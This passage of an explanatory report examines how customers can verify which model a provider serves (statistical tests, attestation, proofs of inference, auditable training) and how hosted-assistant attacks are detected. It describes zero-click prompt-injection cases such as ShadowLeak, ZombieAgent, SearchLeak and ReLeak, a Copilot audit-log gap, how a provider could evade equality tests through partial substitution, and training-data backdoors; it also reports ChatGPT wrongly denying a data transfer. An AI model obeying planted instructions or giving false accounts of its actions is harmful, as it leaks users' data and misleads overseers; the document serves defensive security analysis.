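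Pinning a model version would not have helped, because the faults affected named models whose weights had not changed. Customers' exposure depended on where they bought the model. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The other two faults did not affect those platforms.

Anthropic took weeks to understand the problem even though it had the weights, the servers and the routing records. Its tests had missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. Anthropic told customers on 12 September, in the status page entry *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the root causes. It published the full explanation on 17 September, 43 days after the misrouting began.

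During those weeks, the strange answers were the only evidence customers had. A security team that saw Thai text in an English reply could reasonably have suspected prompt injection and looked for an attacker. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, and the technical detail in its account makes it convincing that faults caused the problem. But customers had no evidence of their own to check that explanation against.

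### Statistical tests of an endpoint

Customers can gather some evidence themselves. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test of whether an endpoint (the address at which a provider serves a model) gives the same distribution of answers as a reference copy. It needs only prompts and outputs and works like this:

1. The tester chooses some prompts, ideally from the customer's own work, and fixes the maximum length of the answers and the temperature, which controls how random they are. Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts and answers of up to 50 tokens.
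2. The tester collects about ten answers to each prompt from the reference model and the same number from the endpoint.
3. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions at which both have the same token.
4. The tester adds the average similarity within the reference answers to the average similarity within the endpoint's answers, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two groups. The result is an estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, a squared distance between the two distributions. It should be close to zero if they are the same.
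5. The tester mixes all the answers together, splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates the score, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits score as high as the real one, the tester concludes that the endpoint differs from the reference.

Suppose two reference answers to a question about a firewall alert are "block the address" and "block the port", while the endpoint answers "allow the address" and "allow the port". If each word is a token, the two answers within each group agree in two positions. The four pairs across the groups agree in 2, 1, 1 and 2 positions, or 1.5 on average, so the score is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1.5 = 1. Two of the three ways to split these four answers into pairs give that same score, so four answers are far too few to show anything, even though the advice appears completely reversed.

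Counting matching positions works better in small samples than counting identical answers, which fails because long answers hardly ever repeat word for word.

With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% in simulations, so it typically detected a real change about three times in four. The changes included 8-bit and 4-bit compression and watermarking, which slightly biases a model's choice of words so that others can recognise its text. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It had more than a 50% chance of detecting a small amount of fine-tuning, even when the model was fine-tuned on code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. In a harder version of the test that compared characters instead of tokens, it detected every swap between unrelated models and about 75% of swaps between close relatives, such as the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions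 of Llama 3.1.

Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints from nine providers, which served four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. At a 5% false-alarm rate, 31 faithful endpoints would produce only one or two false alarms, so chance does not explain the result. Some endpoints' answers differed more from those of Meta's weights than a different model's answers would have.

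Any of the eleven endpoints may have failed the test because of a mistake rather than cheating, such as a wrongly implemented temperature setting. Cai and colleagues note that differences in serving software alone can produce large distances, even at a reputable provider, so they don't think the test can be fully trusted. For a security team, the cause may matter less than the fact that tests of Meta's weights don't necessarily apply to the endpoint the team uses.

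### False alarms and closed models

A team that worries about sudden changes might run the test every day. If the false-alarm rate is 5% and nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is

1 − 0.95^30 ≈ 0.785,

or about 79%. The team should expect one or two a month, and it will probably start ignoring them.

The team could instead repeat the test with fresh samples after each alarm and act only if the second test also detects a change. Both tests give a false alarm on 0.25% of days, which lowers the chance of this happening at least once in a month to about 7%. If the test's power is 77.4%, both tests detect a real and lasting change on about 60% of days, so the team has about a 94% chance of catching it within three days.

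These figures hold only if the results are independent, which requires new reference answers for each test. These are easy to generate with an open-weight model, but nobody outside the provider has reference weights for GPT or Claude. As Zhou and colleagues point out, customers can therefore only compare a closed model with its own past answers. A customer who collected a baseline in March can't go back and collect more answers from that date. If the March sample happened to be unusual, the test may raise false alarms day after day. If the provider was already serving a substitute in March, the baseline describes the substitute, and the test won't detect it.

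Recognising a closed model by its style partly solves this problem. Zhou and colleagues describe LLMmap, a method that distinguished 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy from eight exchanges, even behind an unknown system prompt. It was designed to help attackers find out which model an application uses, but a customer could use it to notice a crude model swap.

### Where output tests and probabilities fail

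Subtler substitutions are harder to catch. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the text of four models from that of their compressed versions. Such classifiers can tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy, but here they scored about 50%, which is no better than chance. Asking the model to identify itself doesn't help much either. The answers usually gave only the model's family name and developer, and correctly reported details such as its size less than 5% of the time. Adding a line to the system prompt saying that the model was Llama was often enough to change its answer to Llama.

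A provider that wants to evade the MMD test can serve the substitute only some of the time. If it sends a fraction q of requests to the substitute, the average of the mixed answers (in the space where the test measures distance) moves only a fraction q of the way from the real model towards the substitute. The score is a squared distance, so it falls to q² of its value for a full swap. With q = 0.2 that is 4%, and the tester needs roughly 25 times as many samples for the same power. This fits what Cai and colleagues found for large Llama models, where replacing 20% of the answers with those of a compressed version made the test useless. On smaller models, they found that the test had little power even against a full swap to the compressed version, a much worse result than Gao and colleagues reported.

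The same arithmetic applies to accidental changes. In the worst hour of Anthropic's routing fault, when 16% of requests were misrouted, the score would have been about 2.6% of the score for a complete switch to the wrong servers. In early August, when 0.8% were misrouted, it would have been less than 0.01% of that score. A customer running the test every day would almost certainly have missed the start of the fault.

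Token probabilities would make a stronger test. They depend closely on the weights, so even compression or a minor update changes them noticeably. But Cai and colleagues found that they also vary a little with the serving software and the type of GPU. The tester again needs a reference copy, and many providers don't return the probabilities. In March 2025 OpenAI offered them for the 20 most likely tokens at each position, while Mistral and Bedrock offered none.

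Providers have a reason to withhold this information. According to Zhou and colleagues, researchers used it to recover one layer of OpenAI production models for less than $20, and providers then restricted the features that made this possible. Similar methods can reveal when a provider has updated a model, so restrictions that protect the weights from theft also deprive customers of one of their better ways to detect changes.

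### Attestation by trusted hardware

An honest provider can offer better evidence than outputs, for example by running the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a processor that protects programs and data from the rest of the machine, including its operator. The chip computes a hash of the software loaded into the TEE, and that software can hash the model's weights. The chip signs the hashes with a key that its manufacturer vouches for. The customer's program then checks the signature and compares the hashes with those it expects. The signed statement, called an attestation, should also cover the encryption key for the customer's connection, because otherwise a provider could show the attestation of one machine and answer from another.

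A hardware attestation proves that a particular program and set of weights were running on a genuine chip. If an outside auditor has tested a closed model and recorded its hash, customers can confirm that they are getting the same model without seeing the weights. They can also detect any later change immediately, without statistical tests. However, an attestation covers only what the chip measured, so a classifier or router on another machine could change without affecting it.

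The protection causes a modest slowdown. Cai and colleagues served Llama-3-8B on an Nvidia H100 chip with and without it. With 64 requests at a time, the protection reduced throughput by less than 3%, from 971 to 943 tokens per second, and increased the wait for the first token from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With a single request, throughput fell by about 15%. Zhou and colleagues cite measurements of less than 7% overhead for most requests, falling almost to zero for larger models.

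The customer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from TEEs, for example by measuring how long operations take. Someone also has to check that the published hash belongs to software that does what the provider claims, which is much easier if the code is public.

Apple runs a production system of this kind, Private Cloud Compute. It combines attestation with published software images and stateless processing, so it doesn't keep users' data after answering. That protects privacy, but an investigator who asks about a particular request will learn only which software was running, not what the user asked. Zhou and colleagues still list verification of closed models at production scale as an open problem. They also reviewed seven groups of standards and laws, including the EU's AI Act, and found none that requires providers to let customers verify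 which model processed a request.

### Proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them. For each answer, it computes a proof that these weights, applied to this prompt, give this result. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. The customer has to trust only standard cryptographic assumptions and that the provider committed to the right model.

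These proofs are slow to produce. Zhou and colleagues report that the zkLLM system has handled models with up to 13 billion parameters, taking just under 15 minutes per proof. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trusting What You Cannot See* that this is the time for a single token, and they put the overhead of such systems at thousands of times ordinary computation. At that rate, proving a 500-token answer one token at a time would take more than five days. A provider might do this for a handful of disputed answers but not for routine traffic.

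Methods that need less computation prove less. With TOPLOC, the provider records compact fingerprints of the model's internal values as it answers. A verifier who can run the same model recomputes the fingerprints and can detect a different model, prompt or numerical precision, while tolerating small differences between machines. The provider of a closed model would have to let someone it trusts run this check. CoIn checks the number of hidden reasoning tokens on a customer's bill and detects up to 94.7% of false counts, but it can't confirm that the contracted model generated the tokens. Zhou and colleagues record no evaluation of zkLLM, TOPLOC or CoIn on a production service.

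### Auditable fine-tuning

A company that fine-tunes a hosted model sends its data to the provider and gets access to a new model. The company can't tell whether the provider used all the data, stopped training early or added something. Jin and colleagues built a system called AFTune to check this by sampling.

The provider publishes a hash of the starting model. It then divides the training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the network over a few training steps. It stores the values that enter and leave each block and sends the customer their hashes. After training, the customer picks some blocks at random. A trusted execution environment (TEE) on the provider's side recomputes those blocks and compares the results with the stored values. The weights never leave the provider, and the provider can't swap the records afterwards because the customer already has the hashes.

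The customer should choose which blocks to check only after the provider has run them, because a provider that knew the choice in advance would tamper only with the other blocks. If the provider tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks and the customer checks 10 at random, the chance of catching it is about 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. But ten random checks would find a single bad block only 1% of the time, so Jin and colleagues suggest choosing blocks to suit the threat. For instance, a customer worried about poisoned data can check the block that receives the data at every training step.

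AFTune added 11–28% to the training time of a 14-billion-parameter model and 18–36% to that of an 8-billion-parameter one, depending on block size. Storage is a bigger burden. The larger model's records took up at least 179 gigabytes per 2,048 training examples, though the provider can delete them after the audit.

The same approach works for individual answers, so it could help an investigator confirm months later that a particular model wrote a particular output. Jin and colleagues needed 32-bit numbers for reliable checks, because rounding errors in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, were large enough to hide an attacker's changes. The customer must also trust the TEE and the hash of the starting model. AFTune is a research system tested on open-weight models, not on a commercial fine-tuning service.

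### Auditable training

AFTune doesn't verify how the starting model was trained. Auditing that original training is harder because even a developer who publishes all the data and code can't normally reproduce the same weights. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. If a machine kept only three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 would give 1,000, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) would give 1,010. Different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders, and the small differences grow over thousands of training steps. An auditor who gets slightly different weights can't tell whether the cause is rounding or a few undisclosed documents in the training data.

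Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, trained a small language model called OPEN-1B to get round this. They fixed the order of every sum, the order of the data and every random choice, so that different kinds of hardware give the same result down to the last bit. They published the training data, a hash for each of the 80,957 steps, and a full copy of the model every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer and compare its hash with the published one.

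A complete audit would still be a large undertaking. The training took 48 H100 chips almost 28 days, which would be more than three and a half years on one chip. Gensyn hopes that many volunteers will each check a few steps, but until they have replayed the whole run, a bad step could go undetected. Auditors also depend on Gensyn's library for reproducible arithmetic, which Donaghy and colleagues describe as proprietary.

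Training this way cost about five times as much as ordinary optimised training. Partly as a result, OPEN-1B learned from a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks where OLMo 2 1B averaged 31.9. Companies competing to build the best model are unlikely to accept these drawbacks soon. Most would also refuse to publish their training data, although a trusted auditor could in principle replay the training steps in private.

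The audit addresses the backdoors that worried Goldwasser and colleagues, in which a dishonest trainer tampers only with the random numbers. Every random choice in OPEN-1B follows from a single published starting value, 42, so a trainer who had used specially chosen numbers instead would fail the replay.

### What proof of identity leaves open

These proofs show that certain weights produced an answer, or that certain data produced the weights, but not that the model is safe. If the weights contain a backdoor, the attestation will be valid even when the backdoor is triggered. The training run for OPEN-1B used about nine-tenths of the 332 million documents Gensyn published for it, and a complete audit would confirm that the model learned from nothing else. The audit would still pass if 250 of the documents used, fewer than one in a million, were poisoned, and that number was enough to create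 a backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues.

If a customer fine-tuned a model on contaminated data, a proof would confirm that the provider had used that data faithfully. A proof would not identify the person who sent the prompt or establish whether an agent's action was authorised.

Proof of a model's identity keeps other evidence about its safety useful for longer. A team that has run 10,000 tests without a failure can keep relying on that result, with all its limits, for as long as the model's hash stays the same. Hashes would also let customers check whether they had used a compromised version, as security teams already can with ordinary software. If a researcher found a backdoor in one version of a hosted model, the provider could publish that version's hash, and each customer could search its stored attestations to see whether and when it had used that version.

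## Detecting an attack from the customer's side

Even a customer that knows exactly which model it is using can miss an attack on that model. To detect one, the customer's security team has to see what the assistant read and did, but much of that happens on the provider's machines.

### A poisoned email, step by step

Suppose an employee connects a hosted assistant to a work mailbox and asks for a summary of the day's messages. One of those messages is from an attacker and contains hidden instructions for the assistant. The assistant follows them and sends a colleague's name and home address to the attacker's server. Researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything.

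The table below assumes that the assistant's tools run on the provider's servers and that the provider keeps full records.

| Step | Trace on the customer's side | Trace in the provider's records |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The email arrives | The message and the mail log | None yet |
| 2. The employee asks for a summary | A connection to the provider | The request |
| 3. The assistant fetches the messages | At most, a routine mailbox access | The tool call and the messages |
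| 4. The model treats the planted text as a command | None | Perhaps some reasoning text, but no record of the cause |
| 5. The assistant sends the data out | None | The destination and the data |
| 6. The assistant returns its summary | An ordinary answer | The same answer |

The customer has the poisoned email and an ordinary-looking conversation, but no sign of a theft. A record of step 5 would reveal the theft, but only the provider and the attacker have one. If the customer's own code ran the tool instead, the request would cross the customer's network, and the firewall there could log the destination.

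Step 4 leaves no direct trace anywhere. Nothing in the model separates instructions from data, so no event marks when a sentence in the email starts to work as a command. A provider that stored the model's activations might be able to reconstruct this later, but it would have to keep an enormous amount of data for every request.

A customer's ability to detect an attack also depends on who assembles the prompt. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides an AI application's work into eight stages and lists records that could expose an attack at each one. In one example, an email search returns a message containing an instruction to delete a folder. The paper recommends checking such results for unexpected fields and very long text, flagging any language that gives orders, and logging where in the prompt the result ends up, because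 models are more likely to follow text near the end. A company that builds its own assistant and runs the email search itself can do all of this, because its code passes the results to the model. A company that buys a finished assistant, such as ChatGPT or Microsoft 365 Copilot, has to leave these checks to the provider.

Flagging instructions works best with tools that return structured data, such as stock levels, where an instruction would be out of place. Zhang and colleagues assume data of this kind, but people routinely email each other instructions. If a company receives 10,000 emails a day and the check wrongly flags 1% of them, analysts will get about 3,000 false alarms a month. If only one poisoned email arrives a month, they may well have stopped reading the alarms by then.

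### Data that left from the provider's servers

ChatGPT's Deep Research agent gathers material for reports, and users can connect it to their Gmail accounts. In 2025 the security company Radware found that a single email could make the agent send personal data from the inbox to an outside server. Radware's *ShadowLeak* reports that the final version of the attack worked every time in repeated tests.

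In earlier demonstrations by other researchers, the data left through the user's browser, for example when it loaded an image in the assistant's answer. A company can inspect that traffic. In ShadowLeak, OpenAI's servers sent the data, so the company's web gateway and the monitoring software on its computers had nothing to inspect. Users saw no sign of the leak either.

Radware reported the flaw to OpenAI on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware and acknowledged it on 3 September. Radware made its findings public on 18 September, about six weeks after the fix, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft*.

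A company that learned of the flaw could search its mailboxes for suspicious messages to check whether anyone had used it against them. If it found one, it would still need OpenAI's record of the addresses the agent had contacted to learn whether any data had left.

### A gap in the audit log

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a company's documents, chats and email. According to Microsoft, the standard audit service logs these interactions automatically. Microsoft runs both the assistant and the file store, so customers depend on this log to find out which files Copilot has opened.

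On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security training company Pistachio, was testing a product that reads Copilot's audit log when he noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without any mention of the file in the log. He then found that he could cause this gap for any file by wording his request in a certain way. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, he gives the example of an employee who collects a company's files before leaving to start a competitor. The company would have no record that the employee had used Copilot to read them.

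Korman reported the problem to Microsoft immediately, and what follows is his account of its response. On 10 July he noticed that Copilot's behaviour had changed, although the status of his report was still "reproducing", the stage before work on a fix begins. On 2 August Microsoft told him that a full fix would arrive on 17 August. He asked when it would issue a CVE, a public identifier that security teams use to track a flaw. Microsoft answered that it issues CVEs only when customers have to take action, and that this fix would reach Copilot automatically. When Korman pointed out that the published policy was different, Microsoft said it had rated the flaw "important", not "critical". Korman concedes that this reason fits the policy, though he disagrees with the policy. On 14 August Microsoft told him it had no plans to disclose the problem.

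Microsoft could have learned of the gap much earlier. Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, described the same problem at the Black Hat conference in August 2024, according to Petri's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaw Allowing Audit Log Evasion*.

The fix seems to have worked. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a test with the kind of request that had caused the gap, and the log listed the files. But a company investigating a leak from before 18 August 2025 could not rely on its old entries, because an entry with no files could mean either that Copilot had opened none or that it had opened files that were not logged.

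Such a company might have been able to fill some of the gaps from other records. The audit log contains only metadata, as Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* explains, but companies can collect the prompts through Microsoft's legal discovery tool. Office 365 IT Pros also found Copilot's full responses in the compliance records stored in users' mailboxes. If a response summarized a contract in detail but its log entry listed no files, that would be a strong sign that the log had missed something. But the company would have needed to know about the flaw to look for this mismatch, and Microsoft had decided not to tell it.

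### Malware that looked like ordinary API use

In July 2025 Microsoft's incident response team investigated an intrusion in which attackers had been inside an organisation's network for several months. The team found malware that received commands through OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building custom assistants. The attackers left encrypted commands in an OpenAI account, and the malware collected them, ran them and returned the results the same way. Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025), named after the malware and published on 3 November, concludes that the purpose was long-term espionage.

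Malware usually has to contact a server that the attackers control, and security teams share lists of such servers as indicators of compromise. Here the malware's traffic appeared on the victim's network only as encrypted connections to OpenAI, which thousands of legitimate programs also contact. The team instead found the malware by looking for Microsoft programming tools that had loaded unusual files. It shared its findings with OpenAI, which identified an API key and account that the attackers had probably used, and disabled both.

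The malware used OpenAI's service only to store and pass on messages, and the attackers did not use a model. OpenAI's records showed that the account had made only a limited number of API calls. Access to the weights of OpenAI's models would therefore not have helped the victim. The evidence was split between the victim, which had the malware, and OpenAI, which had the account.

### Similar cases in 2026

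In January, Radware (2026) announced a successor to ShadowLeak called ZombieAgent. It could plant instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory that made the assistant keep leaking data in later conversations. An investigator who looked only at the conversation where the data leaked would not find the email that caused it. As with ShadowLeak, the attack ran entirely on OpenAI's servers, and the customer's computers and network recorded nothing. Radware had reported the flaw in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, according to BeyondMachines' *ZombieAgent attack techniques exploit ChatGPT connectors to steal data*.

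Another memory flaw, CoSnitch, affected the consumer version of Copilot. United Nations University reports that instructions planted in Copilot's memory survived password changes and sign-outs, the usual first steps after someone breaks into an account. Users could find the instructions by reviewing their memory settings, though most never do. The security company Varonis told Microsoft about the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft released a fix on 18 August 2026. Because Copilot is a hosted service, customers couldn't install a fix themselves in the meantime.

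Varonis also found Reprompt, an attack on the consumer version of Copilot that began when the victim clicked a link. The attacker's server sent the remaining instructions after the first prompt, so a defender couldn't tell from that prompt what the attacker had taken, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026). Reprompt did not affect the business version, but SearchLeak did. Victims of SearchLeak saw only a normal search session, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool*. Microsoft gave SearchLeak a CVE and its highest severity rating, and patched it in June.

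The most recent case is from December. In *ReLeak*, Simonovich (2026) describes three zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot that he and his colleagues at Cato Networks discovered. One sent data out of the environment where Copilot runs code, even though Microsoft's documentation said that outgoing traffic from there was blocked, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). A Russian news report, Pravda.ru's *Ваш рабочий ИИ молча пересылает секреты*, describes the other two. In one, the user's browser sent the data through Microsoft's search engine, Bing. In the other, Microsoft's background processes sent it one to eight minutes after the conversation ended. Only the browser route passed through the customer's equipment. The researchers reported the attacks between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft fixed them on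 17 September, 11 November and 15 November.

Most of these discoveries come from tests run by companies that sell security products. Cato knows of no real attack that used the ReLeak flaws. Radware claims that attackers are already exploiting companies' poor view of what agents do in the cloud, but the legal notice under its announcement classes that claim as a forward-looking statement. The tests give little idea of how many such thefts took place, but they show that customers would have struggled to notice them, so a lack of reports from customers is only weak reassurance.

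### Injected instruction or model error

Suppose a company discovers that its assistant sent a salary spreadsheet to an outside address. An attacker may have planted an instruction in an email, or the assistant may have confused two people named Dana. The tool call could look the same in both cases, but the company should respond differently. If it was an attack, the company has to search other mailboxes for the same email and assume that the attacker has the data. It can handle a mistake by asking the recipient to delete the file and restricting whom the assistant can write to.

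The model's chain of thought might settle the question. If the model wrote that an unknown sender had asked for the spreadsheet in a message, the team would know which message to examine. If the model wrote that it had found Dana in the employee's contacts, a mistake would be more likely. But customers get a summary at most, and it could easily leave out the sentence the team needs.

The team can run an experiment instead. It copies the mailbox to a test account, disables any real sending, and gives the assistant the original request 20 times with the suspicious email present and 20 times without it. Suppose the assistant tries to send the spreadsheet in 12 of the first 20 runs and in none of the others. If the email made no difference, the chance that all 12 attempts would fall in the runs with the email is

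C(20, 12) / C(40, 12) = 125,970 / 5,586,853,480 ≈ 0.00002,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The team could be confident that the email was responsible. It needs many runs because a single one proves little. Radware found that OpenAI's restrictions blocked the same action on some attempts and not on others.

Replaying a suspected attack works as a test only if the service hasn't changed since the incident. A team that replayed a ShadowLeak email in late August 2025 would have seen the agent behave properly, because OpenAI had already fixed the flaw without announcing it. The team might then have wrongly concluded that the email was harmless.

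The raw reasoning would not always explain an attack correctly either, because models' explanations of their own decisions are unreliable, as Casper and colleagues warn. Even an accurate explanation could mislead an investigator. Radware's email presented the theft as a routine personnel task, so a model deceived by it might have written only that it was completing that task.

A model's account of its own actions may also be wrong. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a flaw that let data leave the environment where ChatGPT runs code. In a demonstration, a user uploaded medical test results, and an attacker's server received the patient's name and ChatGPT's assessment. When the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT confidently replied that it had not. The researchers think the model treated this environment as unable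 to send data out, and so did not recognise the transfer. If they are right, its reasoning would probably not have mentioned a transfer either. OpenAI had already found the underlying problem, and finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026.

Providers also have a security reason to hide reasoning. Radware says that seeing parts of the agent's reasoning helped its researchers find a way to make the ShadowLeak attack work. A provider could hide the reasoning from ordinary users but release it to a customer's security team after an incident. The team would still have to check it against the emails and the tool calls.

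### Watching outcomes instead

Some defenders think security teams don't need to know why a model did something, as long as they can see what it did. The security company Elastic takes this view in an analysis of the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. It recommends alerts when a program started by an AI tool touches stored credentials, connects to an unusual destination or sets itself up to keep running. It also advises customers not to trust everything an AI tool does just because they have approved it.

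A good argument for this approach is that an attacker always has to reach the data and send it somewhere, however the malicious instruction is worded. Alerts on those two actions work whether a person, an ordinary program or an agent is responsible, and they don't go out of date when a provider changes its model. They also help analysts choose what to look at first, which matters because Elastic expects attacks by agents to set off far more alerts than usual. Elastic sells the detection rules it recommends, but it acknowledges that they may miss agents built to evade them.

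Microsoft's team found the SesameOp malware from its effects on the victim's machines, without needing to know anything about a model. To help other organisations find it, Microsoft published a search that lists the programs contacting OpenAI's API and counts the machines and days involved. A payroll program on that list would be worth investigating, but the list is less useful in a company where many programs use OpenAI's models legitimately. Program names can also mislead, because SesameOp ran inside another program, and a programming tool that contacts OpenAI may just be helping its user write code. The attackers had been in the network for months before the investigation, so watching for effects did not catch them early.

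In the ShadowLeak attack, an agent sent personal data to an unfamiliar address, but the customer could not see the request because it left from OpenAI's servers. OpenAI could have watched for such requests without understanding the model. A list of permitted destinations might have stopped the attack, but Radware noticed no such restriction on the addresses the agent could open directly. The customer could have prevented the theft, for example by not letting the same agent read a mailbox and browse the open web. It could also have left a decoy password in the mailbox and watched for attempts to use it. Such an attempt would have revealed a theft without OpenAI's help, but not which email or assistant had caused it.

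The Copilot gap is a more awkward case, because the audit log was itself a record of outcomes. A company that followed Elastic's advice and checked the log every day would have seen nothing wrong. It could have tested the log the way Korman did by accident, by asking Copilot to read certain files and then checking that they appeared. If the log missed 5% of reads at random, 60 such tests would have a

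1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95

chance of exposing the fault. But the gap depended on how the user worded the request. As with a backdoor's trigger, tests with other wording could all have passed, while an employee who knew the right wording could have hidden every read.

Monitoring where data is sent can fail to reveal a theft even when the data crosses the customer's own network. Varonis explains in an article for the Cloud Security Alliance that in SearchLeak, Bing passed the stolen data on to the attacker. The ReLeak attack that used the browser also went through Bing. A firewall would have recorded a connection to Microsoft, whose products the company uses all day, and blocking those connections would probably have disrupted services the company pays for. To detect the theft from its destination, the company would have needed Microsoft's record of where Bing sent the request next, which neither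 the model's weights nor its reasoning would have contained.

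## Detecting misuse from the provider's side

Providers hold many records that their customers lack, such as records of where Bing sent the data in the SearchLeak attack. The best argument that hosting a model helps defenders is based on this difference.

### What hosting makes possible

Suppose a criminal uses one account on a hosted model to write phishing emails to forty companies. Each company sees only the emails it receives, but the provider has all the prompts, which may name all forty targets. The provider can look for other accounts that use the same payment card or network address, close them all at once, and warn companies that haven't yet opened the emails. If the criminal instead downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own machine, no provider receives the prompts.

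Providers have acted against some misuse of their models. OpenAI disabled the account behind the SesameOp malware after Microsoft shared its findings. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes a case in which Google acted at an earlier stage of an attack. A Chinese-linked espionage group was using Gemini, Google's hosted model, to design a framework for automated hacking. Google disabled the assets involved while the group was still trying to build the framework, when there was no intrusion for a target's security team to find.

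Open-weight models have advantages for defenders too, mostly in investigating incidents and examining the model.

| Task | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Reading an attacker's prompts | The provider can, if it kept them | Only whoever controls the machine can |
| Cutting an attacker off | The provider can close the account | Nobody can recall the weights |
| Adding a safeguard after release | The provider can apply it to every user | Users can keep the old copy |
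| Replaying an incident | Requires the provider to have kept the same version | Anyone with the same files can try |
| Searching the weights for backdoors | Only the provider and anyone it admits | Anyone with the files |
| Analysing evidence from an attack | The victim sends it to the provider, whose classifiers may block it | The evidence stays on the victim's machines |

A company can, for example, use a hosted model for everyday work and an open-weight one for investigations, but it cannot control which kind its attackers use.

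### From a flagged request to a closed account

Google lists three ways it limits abuse of Gemini: classifiers, protections in the model itself, and disabling malicious accounts. A provider can't close every account that a classifier flags, because almost all requests are harmless. Suppose a provider handles 10 million requests a day, of which attackers send 100. A classifier that flags 99% of the attackers' requests and 0.1% of everyone else's would flag 99 malicious requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 1% of its flags would be correct.

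The provider can do much better by counting flags for each account. Suppose it investigates any account with at least five flags in 50 requests. Even if the classifier flags only 20% of an attacker's requests, the chance that an attacker who sends 50 requests reaches the threshold is

1 − Σ C(50, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(50−k) ≈ 0.98,

where the sum runs from k = 0 to 4. For an innocent account, with a 0.1% chance of a flag on each request, the probability is about two in a billion.

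The calculation wrongly assumes that false alarms are independent. A student on a security course might set off the classifier repeatedly with legitimate questions. The accounts with the most flags will include many such people, so the provider needs other evidence to tell them from attackers.

Some of that evidence comes from linking accounts. An attacker may open several accounts to keep each one below the threshold, or open a new one after a ban. The provider can look for shared payment details, network addresses and nearly identical prompts, then count the flags for the whole group. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, whose operators OpenAI recognised when they returned after a ban.

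A human investigator then has to read the conversations and decide what the user was trying to do. Detection conflicts most directly with privacy at this step. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* describes how hard it is for AI companies to prevent misuse while reassuring users that their conversations are private. Strict limits on who may read conversations protect thousands of innocent users but make it more likely that a serious case will wait for review.

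Evidence from outside the provider can shorten its search for misuse. Google owns Mandiant, a company that investigates intrusions for the organisations attacked. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) drew on Mandiant's investigations as well as on Gemini. If Mandiant finds a phishing email on a victim's server, Google can in principle look for the prompt that produced it. A provider without such a partner depends more on reports from victims, who may not know that a model was involved.

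### What share of misuse providers catch

OpenAI and Google regularly publish reports on misuse. The contents page of OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, lists seven named operations: two scams, one case of "virtual targeting" and four covert influence campaigns. Such cases show that OpenAI catches some attackers, but not how many it misses. A longer list next year could mean better detection or more misuse.

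A company with two separate sources of evidence could estimate the share it misses. Suppose Gemini's monitoring catches 60 hacking groups in a year, Mandiant independently finds 20 groups that used Gemini, and 12 groups are on both lists. Monitoring caught 12 of Mandiant's 20, which suggests a detection rate of 60% and a total of about

60 × 20 / 12 = 100 groups.

Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark some fish and count how many of them turn up in a second catch. The method fails if the two lists aren't independent. A careful group may evade both Gemini's classifiers and Mandiant's investigators, in which case the true detection rate is lower than 60%. Mandiant would also have to establish that a group used Gemini, which is often hard to tell from the victim's side.

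Providers could also hire testers to imitate attackers on ordinary accounts and count how many the monitoring team catches. The test would be most convincing if an outside body ran it without telling the team when to expect it.

### Attackers who use several providers, or none

A single provider may not see enough of an attack to recognise it, which weakens the argument for hosting. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it was increasingly disrupting attackers who appeared to use several AI models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that attackers may use different models at different points in their work. According to Help Net Security, Google found a Chinese-linked espionage group that queried Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's Codex for tasks such as writing exploits and fixing errors.

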